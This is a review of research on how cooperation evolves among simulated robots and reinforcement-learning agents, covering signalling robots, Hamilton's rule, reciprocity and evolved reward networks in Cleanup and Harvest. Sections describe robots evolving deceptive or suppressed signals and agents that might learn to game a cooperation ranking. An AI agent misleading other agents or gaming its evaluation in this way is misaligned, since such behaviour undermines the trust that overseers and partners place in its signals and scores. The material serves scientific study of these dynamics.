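From 2007 to 2011, the Lausanne group of roboticist Dario Floreano and biologist Laurent Keller bred simulated robots that could not reciprocate, because they could not recognise one another or remember past encounters. Any cooperation therefore had to come from how the experimenters chose parents and formed groups. The researchers varied these two factors separately, selecting parents by either their own score or their colony's, and forming colonies of either clones or unrelated robots.

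### A blue light with no fixed meaning

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put ten robots in an arena three metres square, with a food source near one corner and a poison source near the opposite one. Both sources gave off red light, so a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under each, which was grey at the food and black at the poison. In each one-minute trial, a robot gained a point for every 50 milliseconds at the food and lost one for every 50 milliseconds at the poison.

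Each robot could also switch on a blue ring around its body, which the others could see. Lighting up carried no direct penalty, but attracting other robots to the food put a robot's own place there at risk, because only eight of the ten fitted around it and they sometimes pushed each other away. A colony therefore does best if any robot that finds the food lights up there, while each robot does best if the others light up and it stays dark.

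A small neural network controlled each robot. Its ten inputs connected directly to three outputs, two for the tracks and one for the blue light. The robot's genome encoded the 30 connection weights in 240 bits. The bits were random in the first generation, so the robots could not yet find food and the blue light had no meaning. Floreano and colleagues then evolved populations of 100 colonies for 500 generations under four treatments.

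| Treatment | Parents | New colonies | Colony performance with working lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, colony selection | All robots from the best 20 colonies | 100 new genomes, ten copies of each | Higher than without lights |
| Clones, individual selection | The best 200 robots from any colony | 100 new genomes, ten copies of each | Higher |
| Unrelated robots, colony selection | All robots from the best 20 colonies | 1,000 new genomes, sorted at random | Higher |
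| Unrelated robots, individual selection | The best 200 robots from any colony | 1,000 new genomes, sorted at random | Lower |

Every treatment had 200 parents. The program paired them at random, recombined the genomes of about one pair in twenty, kept one genome from each pair and flipped each of its bits with 1% probability. Each treatment had 20 replicates, all starting from new random genomes, and 20 control replicates in which the lights did not work.

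The treatments differed even in the controls, where clones under colony selection foraged best, unrelated robots under colony selection foraged worst, and the two treatments with individual selection fell in between. Comparing each treatment with its own control therefore shows the effect of signalling.

Either cloning or colony selection was enough to make signalling useful. When colony members are clones, hiding food from them does little to spread a robot's genome, because they carry the same genome, even if the program selects parents by individual score. Under colony selection, a robot gets no extra copies for outscoring the rest of its colony. Signalling reduced performance only when colony members were unrelated and competed individually.

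### Colonies stuck with the poorer signal

Clones under colony selection evolved two different signalling systems. In 12 of the 20 replicates, robots lit up mainly near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Signalling at the food worked better, with an average score of 259.6 compared with 197.0 for signalling at the poison. Floreano and colleagues suggest this is because a robot can keep signalling while it feeds, and because its blue light remains visible when other feeding robots block the red light of the food.

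No replicate of this treatment switched signalling systems in the last 200 generations, even though the poorer system scored 24% less. To switch, the robots would have to change where they light up and how they respond to blue light at the same time. If a mutation makes them light up at the food while they still flee from blue light, the signal drives the colony away from its food. If a mutation makes them approach blue light while it still marks the poison, they head for the poison.

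Populations switched from poison signalling to food signalling more easily where poison signalling was less developed. Clones under colony selection that signalled at the poison did so 82.3% of the time when they detected it, compared with 18.3% for clones under individual selection and 24.0% for unrelated robots under colony selection. Three replicates of clones under individual selection and one of unrelated robots under colony selection switched to food signalling in the last 200 generations. Colony selection produced cooperation, but it could also keep a population using the poorer signalling system.

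A less efficient signalling system can still win when populations compete. Wischmann, Floreano and Keller (2012), in *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, found two signalling strategies among 20 populations of foraging robots. A population's strategy depended on the order in which new traits had appeared. The more complex strategy was less efficient, but populations using it outperformed the others when the researchers made all 20 compete.

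### Deception among unrelated robots

Unrelated robots under individual selection tended to light up far from the food in all 20 replicates. In 17 of the 20, other robots still moved towards these lights, although one would expect them to avoid the lights. These colonies did worse than colonies whose lights did not work. Floreano and colleagues call this deceptive signalling, a term that describes the effect on other robots and does not imply intent in a network with 30 weights.

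Their explanation starts with the early generations, when robots lit up at random. Once robots could find food and stay there, they crowded around it, so blue light was more common near the food than elsewhere. Selection then favoured robots that approached blue light. After that, a robot could reduce competition at the food by lighting up somewhere else. The attraction to blue light did weaken over the last 200 generations, as expected if robots were slowly adapting to a misleading signal.

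In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tested this account, again with unrelated robots under individual selection. In one experiment, they forced the robots to light up at random half of the time. Within about ten generations, the robots evolved to approach blue light, although it indicated food only because robots crowded there. In another experiment, they let the use of the light evolve. The light became more informative about the location of food until generation 16. Robots then began to light up less, especially near the food, and after about 50 generations they did so less often there than near the poison or in the rest of the arena. This looks more like hiding food than signaling food where there is none.

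The robots never entirely stopped lighting up near the food. As fewer did so, the others responded less to blue light, so a robot that still lit up there lost little. Selection against these robots weakened until new mutations produced them as fast as selection removed them. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half of the time they were there. A population can therefore contain many honest signallers even when selection works against honesty.

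In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010) kept individual selection throughout and varied relatedness in five steps from 0 to 1. Each setting had 30 populations, each with 100 groups of eight robots. As relatedness rose, the blue light became a more reliable guide to food. Foraging also improved, though not significantly beyond a relatedness of 0.75. When the researchers made the robots blind to blue light, relatedness had no significant effect on foraging, so the improvement must have come through the signals. Unrelated robots that could see the blue light foraged worse than those that could not.

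The amount of signalling was a poor measure of cooperation, because populations that used the light more foraged better when the robots were clones but worse when they were unrelated. *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling* reports a similar breakdown in living bacteria. In its selection experiment, lower relatedness led to less signalling and to less of the cooperative behaviour that depends on it.

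### Group scores and passengers

Among the controls, unrelated robots under colony selection were the worst foragers, even though colony selection seems an obvious remedy for exploitation. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) explain why in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*. They again compared clones with mixed teams of unrelated robots, and individual with team selection. This time, ten robots the size of sugar cubes pushed tokens to a white wall. One robot could move a small token, but a large token needed at least two.

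There were three tasks, each with 20 runs of 300 generations for every combination. In the first, the arena contained six small tokens, each worth one point to the robot that delivered it. In the second, there were four large tokens, each worth one point to every team member, including those that had not helped. The third task used both kinds with the same rewards. A robot could then earn as much from a small token as from a large one, and pushing the small one put it ahead of its team-mates.

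When no cooperation was necessary, mixed teams under individual selection did best, because a mixed team tests ten genomes at once and a team of clones tests only one. The advantage disappeared when Waibel and colleagues gave every combination the same number of genomes and tests. Mixed teams under team selection still did worst.

The reason is that a team score gives every member the same credit, however much each contributed. Suppose one robot delivers two tokens and every other robot delivers one. If the program selects parents in proportion to individual scores, this robot is twice as likely as any other to become a parent. If it selects in proportion to team totals, the robot's team has 11 points and the others have 10, so the robot is only 1.1 times as likely to become a parent as a robot in another team. Its nine team-mates get the same advantage. Price's equation leads to the same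 result, because when robots are sorted randomly into teams of ten, on average only about a tenth of the variation is between teams. Team selection still favours robots that deliver more, but much more weakly than individual selection does.

Clones avoid this problem because the passengers carry the same genome as the robot that did the work. In the task with only large tokens, the best teams of clones scored up to 70% higher than mixed teams. Part of the gap arose because robots received the shared reward whether or not they had pushed. When the researchers instead gave five points to each of the two pushing robots, mixed teams under individual selection overtook mixed teams under team selection. They still scored lower than the clones, possibly because each robot had to coordinate with nine different partners that changed every generation.

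In the task with both kinds of token, mixed teams had similar total scores under individual and team selection, but they behaved differently. Under individual selection they collected most of the small tokens and few large ones, which amounts to defection. Under team selection they preferred large tokens, as the clones did, but remained inefficient. The total score alone therefore doesn't distinguish defection from inefficient cooperation.

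Waibel and colleagues also showed that changing how rewards are shared can quickly reduce cooperation. They evolved mixed teams under individual selection for 300 generations, giving the ten points for each large token to the two robots that pushed it. The teams came to prefer large tokens. The researchers then divided the ten points equally among all team members. By generation 500, the teams preferred small tokens and their total score had fallen. As in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the average robot ended up worse off, with a lower score on the same measure used to select parents. Some cooperation remained, but only because the simple networks could not reliably tell the two kinds of token apart.

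### A test of Hamilton's rule

Large tokens make it hard to state the cost and benefit of helping. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) therefore used food items that a single robot could push. For each item a robot delivered, its network determined whether it kept the reward, worth c points, or shared it. If it shared, it got nothing and the other seven members of its group split b points equally. The program then selected robots in proportion to their own points, including those received from others. Hamilton's rule predicts that sharing will spread if relatedness is greater than c/b.

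To set relatedness, Waibel and colleagues mixed clones in different proportions. A group with seven copies of one genome and one copy of another has a relatedness of about 0.75, because there are 8 × 7 = 56 ways to choose a robot and a group-mate, and in 7 × 6 = 42 of them the two are clones. By the same calculation, proportions of 6:1:1 and 3:3:2 give values near 0.5 and 0.25. The researchers combined five values of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and for each of the 25 settings they evolved 20 populations of 200 groups for 500 generations.

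At every ratio, sharing became common once relatedness exceeded c/b and stayed rare when relatedness was lower. With a c/b of 0.01, for example, robots shared most of their food at every relatedness of 0.25 or more, and almost none when they were unrelated. When relatedness equalled c/b, where the rule predicts no selection either way, average sharing stayed close to its starting value of one half, while individual populations drifted far apart.

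The rule worked even though some assumptions in its usual derivation, such as that mutations have small effects, did not hold for the robots. In tests on two of the settings, more than 40% of moderate mutations changed a robot's performance by over a quarter. Nearly 60% had effects that depended on which version of another gene the robot carried.

However, the payoffs were additive by design. A shared item was worth the same however many other robots shared, whereas the benefit of pushing a large token, like that of cleaning in Cleanup, depends on how many others help. *On Hamilton's Rule and Inclusive Fitness Theory with Nonadditive Payoffs* (2016) argues that redefining b and c as regression coefficients extends the rule to such cases in a formally correct way but raises conceptual problems. The robot test covered only additive payoffs, so it does not settle that dispute.

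### Why reciprocity did not evolve

Unlike the robots described so far, those in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (André and Nolfi, 2016) had the means to reciprocate. Two robots foraged together for 20,000 time steps, and now and then one got stuck and turned blue. It broke free five times faster if its partner came close and stayed there, which took time away from the partner's foraging. A robot's fitness was the number of food items it ate, not counting its partner's.

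When the robots had no memory, clones evolved to help each other, while unrelated robots evolved to avoid a stuck partner. André and Nolfi then gave each robot an input that recorded how often its partner had helped it when it was stuck. After 2,000 generations in each of ten runs, unrelated robots still rarely helped, and a partner's past behaviour did not affect how they treated it.

The networks were capable of reciprocity. André and Nolfi bred an efficient Reciprocator by rewarding robots for helping when the memory input was high and penalising them for helping when it was low. They also bred a Selfish type that almost never helped and a Helper that always helped. The table shows the average payoff to the robot named on the left.

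| | With Selfish | With Helper | With Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 152 | 205 | 160 |
| **Helper** | 132 | 198 | 175 |
| **Reciprocator** | 147 | 203 | 173 |

A Reciprocator earns 5 less than a Selfish robot when the partner is Selfish, but 13 more when the partner is a Reciprocator. Reciprocators can therefore spread among Selfish robots once they make up a little over a quarter of the population. When André and Nolfi simulated populations in which a single mutation could turn any type into any other, reciprocity did evolve, cycling with selfishness in populations of 100 and predominating in populations of 10,000. It also persisted in all 15 runs in which they added about one Reciprocator per generation to an evolving population of robots.

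The obstacle to reciprocity was the number of mutations it required. André and Nolfi bred 62 reciprocating genotypes that were as similar as possible to the Selfish genotype, and even the closest differed from it in 15 places. Robots with only some of these mutations did badly. Some stayed so close to their partners that they failed to eat, and others collided with them and could not get away. Selection can't gradually improve a clumsy reciprocator, because reciprocating is an advantage only when a good share of the population already does it.

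Two starting conditions that might have helped reciprocity evolve also failed to produce it. Populations that started with unconditional Helpers stopped helping before any of them began to help selectively. Populations that first evolved with clones as partners half of the time did not become reciprocal once all partners were unrelated.

These results qualify the work on memory-one strategies, in which tit-for-tat differs from unconditional defection in only two of the four numbers that define a strategy. Even if reciprocity is stable and profitable, a population that has to build it through many small changes may not reach it. André and Nolfi do not claim that reciprocity can never evolve, and it has evolved in some animals. An experimenter can also avoid this problem by supplying a working reciprocator.

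### Limits of the robot experiments

All these robots had tiny networks of 30 to 182 connection weights, and none learned during its lifetime. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, conclude from this simplicity that cooperation and altruism do not require sophisticated cognition. But the simplicity also limited exploiters, because the robots could not single out particular partners or pretend to be kin. Agents that learn could do both, and copies of one network might behave differently as they gain different experience.

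The experimenters also fixed relatedness by making the same proportion of clones in every generation, so no mutation could change which robots met. The foraging tasks did not reward specialisation, and Waibel and colleagues warn that their preference for clones may not carry over to tasks that do. Cleanup is such a task, since some agents can clean the river while others pick apples.

Almost all the evolution took place in simulation. The Lausanne group transferred some of the evolved networks to real robots, where they produced much the same behaviour as in simulation. But Floreano and Keller note that evolved robots often exploit peculiarities of their environment and fail when these are missing. The deceptive signalling may have depended on one such peculiarity, since it began with robots crowding around a single source of food.

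Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, compares evolutionary robotics to animal husbandry and argues that it models artificial rather than natural selection. This objection matters less for artificial populations, because their designers are also breeders. His other objections, that the arenas are sparse and that the robots evolve only a little from the experimenter's original design, apply more widely.

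Some evidence suggests that kinship effects also occur in robots whose networks change during their lifetimes. According to *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, robots that learn from one another can reduce their own chances of survival to help the robots they share information with.

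## Evolved reward networks in the Cleanup and Harvest games

The Lausanne robots did not learn during their lifetimes, so a mutation changed their behaviour directly. Agents that learn are harder to breed for cooperation. An agent may inherit a habit of cleaning the river in Cleanup, but cleaning earns it no reward, so reinforcement learning soon trains the habit away. Wang and colleagues therefore evolved the rewards that agents learn from, rather than their behaviour. They drew on an evolutionary theory of reward, a fairness reward that other researchers had hand-designed for the same two games, and agents that had learned to play a team video game from evolved rewards.

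### Why the best reward may differ from fitness

Animals do not learn from how many offspring they have. They learn from food, pain and novelty, and evolution presumably made exploration and play enjoyable because they helped earlier generations to reproduce. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition. Take an agent that learns from rewards, a set of environments it might live in, and a fitness function that scores its whole life. The optimal reward function r* is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it:

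r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent's life spent learning from reward r, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over possible environments and chance events. Fitness itself is one candidate for r, so the optimal reward can't do worse than fitness. It can do better because an agent has only one limited life in which to learn.

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lived on a small grid with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box held food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it in the step after opening the box. Fitness was the amount eaten. In the harder condition, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one rewarded eating and penalized a hungry agent by 0.05 per step, or by only 0.01 if it had just opened a box. This difference led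 the agent to open boxes while they were still empty, so it had already learned to open them when food appeared. Under some other reward functions, the agent kept the boxes open more of the time but spent too little time eating.

That agent was alone in its environment, so the reward that was best for its fitness harmed nobody. In a social dilemma, the reward that most increases an agent's fitness may lead it to exploit the others.

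### Inequity aversion designed by hand

Hughes and colleagues wrote a social reward themselves, using a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes. An agent with this reward loses some of it whenever its recent earnings differ from those of another player:

u_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

Here r_i is what agent i earns from the game in this step, N is the number of players, and e is a running total of each player's earnings that gives older earnings less weight. The formula uses running totals because two agents rarely eat an apple in the same step. The α term applies when others are ahead (disadvantageous inequity), and the β term applies when the agent is ahead (advantageous inequity). Hughes and colleagues describe the two terms as simplified models of envy and guilt.

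The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With these values, an agent 8 points ahead of all four others loses 0.4 per step. An agent 8 points behind one player and level with the rest loses 10 per step. It can remove most of that loss at once by fining the leader, because the fine takes 50 off the leader's running total.

This helps explain why the two kinds of aversion worked in different games. In Cleanup, groups of five agents with advantageous aversion earned a high total reward, with two of them consistently cleaning. An agent that is ahead can shrink its penalty by cleaning, since this grows apples for the others. Disadvantageous aversion did not help there, because fining a free-rider does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, where cooperation means holding back, disadvantageous aversion worked much better, and one such agent in a group of five was enough to make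 the harvest sustainable. But the group lost a lot of reward to fines.

Hughes and colleagues also found that delaying the inequity signal removed its benefit. The reward helps because it arrives while agents are doing the damage, long before the apples run out. The researchers called agents with advantageous inequity aversion "quite exploitable", since cooperation in Cleanup required a whole group of them. They left open whether evolution could produce inequity aversion in learning agents.

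### Internal rewards evolved for team victory

Evolution had already produced useful rewards in a game without a social dilemma. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in teams of two. A team wins by carrying the most enemy flags back to its base in five minutes. An agent trained only on wins and losses learned nothing, because one result per game gives too little information about thousands of actions. Each agent therefore had a table of internal rewards for 13 game events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Reinforcement learning trained the agent on these rewards, while population-based training changed the table to increase the team's chance of winning.

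To compare two agents, the program estimated how a team of two copies of one would fare against two copies of the other. If an agent's estimated chance of winning was below 70%, the losing agent copied the better one's policy, internal rewards and learning settings, with occasional changes of 20% up or down. An agent should gain little from relying on good team-mates under this rule, because the estimate pairs it with a copy of itself.

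Early in training, evolution gave agents a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for letting them score both doubled. The finished agents beat strong human players, and a pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Agents that learned from the game's standard points stopped improving at a lower level.

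In capture the flag, team-mates win or lose together, so selection never favours one at the other's expense. Wang and colleagues evolved rewards for games in which selection can favour one player at another's expense. Their rewards depend on how the other players are doing, not on game events as in capture the flag.

### A reward network with two units

In Wang and colleagues' design, an agent's total reward is the sum of what it earns from the game, r^E, and an intrinsic reward u:

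r_i = r_i^E + u_i, where u_i = vᵀ σ(Wᵀf_i + b)

The vector f_i holds five numbers, one for each player, with the agent's own always first. A neural network with two hidden units turns them into the intrinsic reward. Each unit multiplies the five numbers by its weights in W, then adds up the products and its bias from b. The function σ replaces a negative result with zero, and the two weights in v combine the units' outputs. The network has only 14 adjustable numbers, all of which evolve.

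In the backward-looking version, the inputs are the players' recent earnings. At each step, the program multiplies each player's running total by 0.975 and adds whatever the player has just earned. An apple counts for half as much after about 27 steps, and a player that eats one every ten steps has a total of about 4. In the forward-looking version, the inputs are the players' own estimates of the game reward they will each earn from now on.

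As an invented example, suppose the five recent totals are 2, 4, 1, 0 and 3, every weight in W is 0.1, the biases are 0 and −2, and the output weights are 0.5 and −1. The inputs add up to 10, so the first unit gives 1. The second gives 1 − 2 = −1, which σ turns into 0. The intrinsic reward is 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 0.5. If everyone had been eating four times as fast, the units would give 4 and 2, and the intrinsic reward would be 2 − 2 = 0. Such a network rewards agents when the group eats at a moderate rate and stops rewarding them when it eats too fast. If the second output weight were 0, the reward would rise with the number of apples eaten.

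### How training and copying work together

Wang and colleagues kept a population of 50 policies and ran 500 games in parallel. In the version with shared reward networks, the reward networks form a population of their own, and an episode goes like this:

1. The program draws five policies and a single reward network, which all five agents use.
2. They play for 1,000 steps. At every step, the network computes an intrinsic reward for each agent from the five players' earnings.
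3. Each policy learns from its own total reward, by reinforcement learning.
4. The program updates the fitness scores. A policy's fitness depends on what that agent earned from the game, and the reward network's fitness on what all five earned together.
5. Policies and reward networks that have had enough play since their last change (4 million steps) can then be replaced by mutated copies of better ones.

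Each new episode makes up only a thousandth of a fitness score, so one lucky game barely changes it. Fitness counts apples minus points lost to fines and leaves out the intrinsic reward. A reward network therefore can't improve its fitness just by giving agents more intrinsic reward without changing what they do.

In one version, each agent has its own reward network, and the program copies the network and policy together according to that agent's earnings. The program groups agents either at random or by what Wang and colleagues call assortative matchmaking, which ranks agents by how cooperative they have recently been and puts neighbours in the ranking into the same game. In Cleanup, the ranking uses the number of steps an agent spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, it compares the agent's earnings with the average and treats low earners as cooperators.

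### What happened under each condition

The results below are for the group's total reward per episode. All the reward networks look backward except the one in the last row.

| Reward network | Partners | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (PBT only) | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Matched by cooperation | Same as PBT only | Same as PBT only |
| Individual | Random | No better than PBT only | Moderately better |
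| Individual | Matched by cooperation | Very high | Very high |
| Shared | Random | As high as with matching | As high as with matching |
| Shared, forward-looking | Random | Better than PBT only, but lower and less stable | Better than PBT only, but lower and less stable |

A total of 0 in Cleanup means almost no apples grew, because agents did not clean. In Harvest, a group gets 400 when everyone picks as fast as possible and the trees are soon bare. Shared backward-looking networks also matched the hand-designed inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues.

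Wang and colleagues report that individual reward networks tend to evolve to be selfish when partners are random, as we would expect from the example of the two groups of ten.

It is more surprising that matching did not help agents without reward networks, since assortment is supposed to be what cooperators need. But selection can favour cooperators only if agents differ in how cooperative they are. Without an intrinsic reward, learning pushes every policy towards the apple field however cooperative its partners are, so there are soon no real cooperators left to match. A reward network preserves the difference, because an agent that gets a reward for cleaning keeps learning to clean. This explanation is an inference from the results, though it agrees with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that both the social reward and the matching were necessary.

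The intrinsic reward also makes up for the learning algorithm's short horizon. The agents discount future rewards by 1% per step, so an apple 300 steps away counts for about 5% of one they can eat now. Stripping a patch in Harvest loses the group most of its apples much later than that, so the loss barely affects learning. Fitness counts every apple in the episode equally, so evolution can turn a distant loss into an immediate reward or penalty for the agent, much as inequity aversion did in the experiments of Hughes and colleagues.

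The forward-looking version probably did worse because its inputs are useless until agents have learned to predict their own rewards. Wang and colleagues mention that it did very well when they let learning signals pass between agents through these predictions, but they did not pursue this approach because each agent was no longer learning on its own.

One weakness is that the error bands on the main curves show variation among the agents of a population. Those agents share an evolutionary history, so the bands give little indication of how much the outcome would vary across repeats of the whole experiment. The robot studies used 20 or more populations per condition, and some of those populations settled on different signals under identical rules.

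### Fines, equality and the evolved weights

Agents could fine one another in both games but seldom did in Cleanup. In Harvest, agents with individual or forward-looking networks fined more often than those with shared backward-looking ones. Each fine takes 51 points from the group's total, which helps explain those agents' lower scores. The best networks therefore matched the hand-designed reward without relying on constant fines.

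Earnings in Harvest were very equal with shared backward-looking networks and less equal with forward-looking ones. In Cleanup they were less equal overall, even in groups that earned a lot. Wang and colleagues point out that equality is not necessarily best in Cleanup. If two agents clean while three pick, nobody loses time crossing the map, but the pickers get all the apples. Neither fitness score penalizes this inequality, because one counts only the group's total earnings and the other only an agent's own.

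Evolution produced different reward networks in the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights ended up close to zero. In Harvest, both were large and had opposite signs. The biases showed a similar pattern. The input weights took arbitrary positive values in both games. Wang and colleagues attribute this to random partners, since there is no reason to treat the player in third place differently from the one in fourth if both change every episode.

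They suggest that in Cleanup it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding, while Harvest also required something to keep agents from taking too much. The invented network above shows how opposite signs can do this. Their interpretation is plausible, but they did not test it by moving a network from one game to the other or removing one of its units.

The weights also bear on whether evolution can produce inequity aversion. Wang and colleagues say that the two output weights correspond roughly to the α and β of the hand-designed reward. But inequity aversion depends on the difference between two players' earnings. If only one unit matters and all its input weights are positive, the network can add earnings but can't subtract one player's from another's. The Cleanup networks therefore seem closer to plain altruism, which *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*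 (2023) defines as a reward that mixes an agent's own earnings with the group average. In Harvest, the two units together could compare players' earnings, so inequity aversion remains possible there.

### Why a selfish reward network gains nothing from a group that shares it

Suppose four agents in Cleanup each spend part of the episode cleaning the river and eat 80 apples, while a fifth stays in the field and eats 120. If each agent has its own reward network, the fifth agent's selfish network scores highest, and the program copies it. Now suppose a mutation produces the same selfish network in a population of shared networks. When the program draws it, all five agents receive it and stay in the field. The river remains dirty, no apples grow, and the network scores 0. It never plays alongside a cooperative network, so it can't benefit from other agents' cleaning.

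Reward networks do not vary within a group, so the within-group term of Price's equation is zero and all selection takes place between groups. Their relatedness is 1, as in a colony of cloned robots. But the robots shared everything they inherited, whereas Wang and colleagues' agents share only the reward network and have separate policies, which the program draws at random.

Policies can therefore still free-ride. A policy that leaves the cleaning to others eats more apples, and the program copies policies according to their own earnings. Wang and colleagues don't examine why this doesn't bring defection back. A likely reason is that each copy keeps learning for at least 4 million steps before the program can change it again, and during that time it gets an intrinsic reward when others eat, so learning can undo what the copying favoured. If the program copied policies much more often, defection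 might return.

### Sharing or group fitness?

With random partners, Wang and colleagues tried only two of the four possible combinations of reward network and fitness score.

| | Fitness from one agent's earnings | Fitness from the group's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual reward networks** | No gain in Cleanup, some in Harvest | Not tried |
| **Shared reward network** | Not tried | High scores in both games |

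Sharing and group fitness always changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them produced the cooperation. The Lausanne group had separated the same two factors in its signalling robots and found that either was enough, but those robots did not learn and played a different game.

There is a good argument that sharing would have been enough here too. If a shared network were scored on the earnings of one group member, picked at random after each episode, its average score over many episodes would be a fifth of the group's total. The networks would then rank in the same order as under group fitness, only with more noise. A selfish network would still do badly, because every agent it was scored on would belong to a group where nobody cleans.

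Group fitness without sharing would probably work less well, because all five networks in a group would get equal credit regardless of what each contributed. Team selection among unrelated robots has the same problem.

The two versions also differ in a third way. An individual reward network is copied along with its agent's policy, whereas shared reward networks have their own population. Wang and colleagues argue that this separation itself helps, because policies compete only with policies, reward networks compete only with reward networks, and a reward network has to work with many different policies. Running the two missing combinations while keeping the separation fixed would show how much each of the other two changes contributed.

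### Honest signals and missing mutants

Every agent's intrinsic reward depends on the exact earnings of all five players, including those outside its 15-by-15 window. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real systems seldom provide this information. They assumed it was available so that they could study how rewards evolve without unreliable signals, and proposed adding noise, hiding some of the information or allowing deception as next steps. The experiment with robots at a food source suggests that unreliable signals would matter, since selection among unrelated competitors made the robots' signals less honest.

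The matchmaker has even better information because it uses each agent's actual record, which agents can't misreport. Wang and colleagues compare it to a greenbeard mechanism and note that learning agents can't normally observe honest signs of cooperation. The ranking can still be wrong or manipulated. In Harvest, it treats low earnings as cooperation, so an agent that is bad at picking or has just been fined also counts as a cooperator. In Cleanup, an agent might be able to get matched with cooperators by using the cleaning action where there is nothing to clean. Neither problem prevented high scores in the experiment, but an agent that learned to manipulate its ranking could make the matching ineffective.

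Agents can also choose their own partners instead of being matched from outside. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), cooperation emerged when selfish learners saw how possible partners had behaved in previous interactions, chose one and played a two-player dilemma with it. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) proved in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* that partner selection promotes cooperation under simple rules, because it changes which opponents an agent meets and so which behaviour earns more reward. The agents still depend on an accurate record of their partners' past behaviour.

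The most serious limitation is that the shared version leaves out an important test of stability. Biologists usually test whether a trait is stable by introducing a mutant without it. The mutant that matters most here is an agent that learns only from its own apples while the other four use the shared network, but it cannot arise because no agent in the shared version can have a private reward network.

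Such an agent would probably do very well in Cleanup. The evolved networks there reward agents when others eat, and there is no reason for them to treat partners differently. The four cooperators would get as much intrinsic reward from the free-rider's apples as from anyone else's, so they would have no incentive to stop cleaning for it. Hughes and colleagues found the same weakness in their agents with advantageous aversion. The outcome in Harvest is harder to predict because its networks may give agents a reason to respond to overpicking.

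Cooperation with shared networks therefore holds as long as someone ensures that every agent uses them. A designer who builds all the agents can do that, but it would be much harder in a system that agents from different designers can join.

### Replications and related work

There seems to be no published replication of Wang and colleagues' experiment. The closest extension is *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022). Wang and colleagues had suggested that a shared reward network could represent a cultural norm, which spreads when the groups that hold it succeed. Yaman and colleagues modelled norms explicitly, as a table of how much an agent in one role must pay to, or take from, a neighbour in another role.

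In one of their two games, agents choose to forage, hunt, clean or guard a settlement. Cleaning and guarding earn nothing, but if nobody does them, waste and attacks ruin everyone's income. Each agent learns which role earns it the most after the transfers. The program changes the table slightly and keeps the new version if it raises the group's average payoff, minus a small penalty for each rule in the table. One evolved norm had hunters take 1.45 from each forager and pay 0.60 to each cleaner. Agents that clean are therefore actually paid, whereas Wang and colleagues' agents get only an internal reward.

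Selfish learners without norms did worst. Agents that learned from their neighbours' payoffs did better, but not as well as selfish agents under an evolved norm. This counts against plain altruism in games that require a division of labour, because altruism doesn't determine which role each agent should take. However, in two of the five versions of the other game, which involves a shared pasture, only 4 and 7 of 30 runs found a norm that kept the pasture alive when rules carried a charge. Such uneven results are a good reason to run the Cleanup and Harvest experiments repeatedly as well.

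Yaman and colleagues also combine sharing with group fitness. Everyone in the group follows the same table, which the program selects on the group's payoff. Agents can't refuse to pay, and the researchers justify this by assuming a second norm that requires people to enforce the first. As in the shared reward networks, no mutant can arise to test the arrangement.

*Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) searched for rewards that would teach an agent to play Pong in different ways. One goal, which the paper called cooperation, was to keep the ball in play as long as possible. The surviving reward function for this goal rewarded the agent while the ball was between the paddles and when it got past the opponent. A person would probably not have chosen the second part. But the game contains no social dilemma, so the result supports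 searching for rewards in general, not the evolution of altruism.

Other researchers still design social rewards by hand. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines altruism with fairness, using coefficients chosen by a preliminary search. In a two-player Cleanup, agents with this reward collected significantly more than agents with inequity aversion. In most pairs without a social reward, one agent did all the cleaning and the other did nearly all the eating.

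Inequity aversion also did poorly in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), which used a four-player Harvest where two agents start near the apples and two farther away. When agents were trained on the group's total reward, the two near the apples learned to manage them sustainably but left less for the others. Selecting a reward network on the group's total would not penalize this inequality either.

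A single shared network also gives every agent the same social preferences. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) gave agents different degrees of concern for others, reported that this diversity can benefit the group, and suggested using evolution to find the best mix for each environment. According to *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), agents from mixed populations also learned policies that generalised better, so selection might favour variety. But evolving a mix would require reward networks to differ within a group, and agents with selfish networks could then exploit cooperators again.

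## Populations that grow with their returns and agents that favour kin

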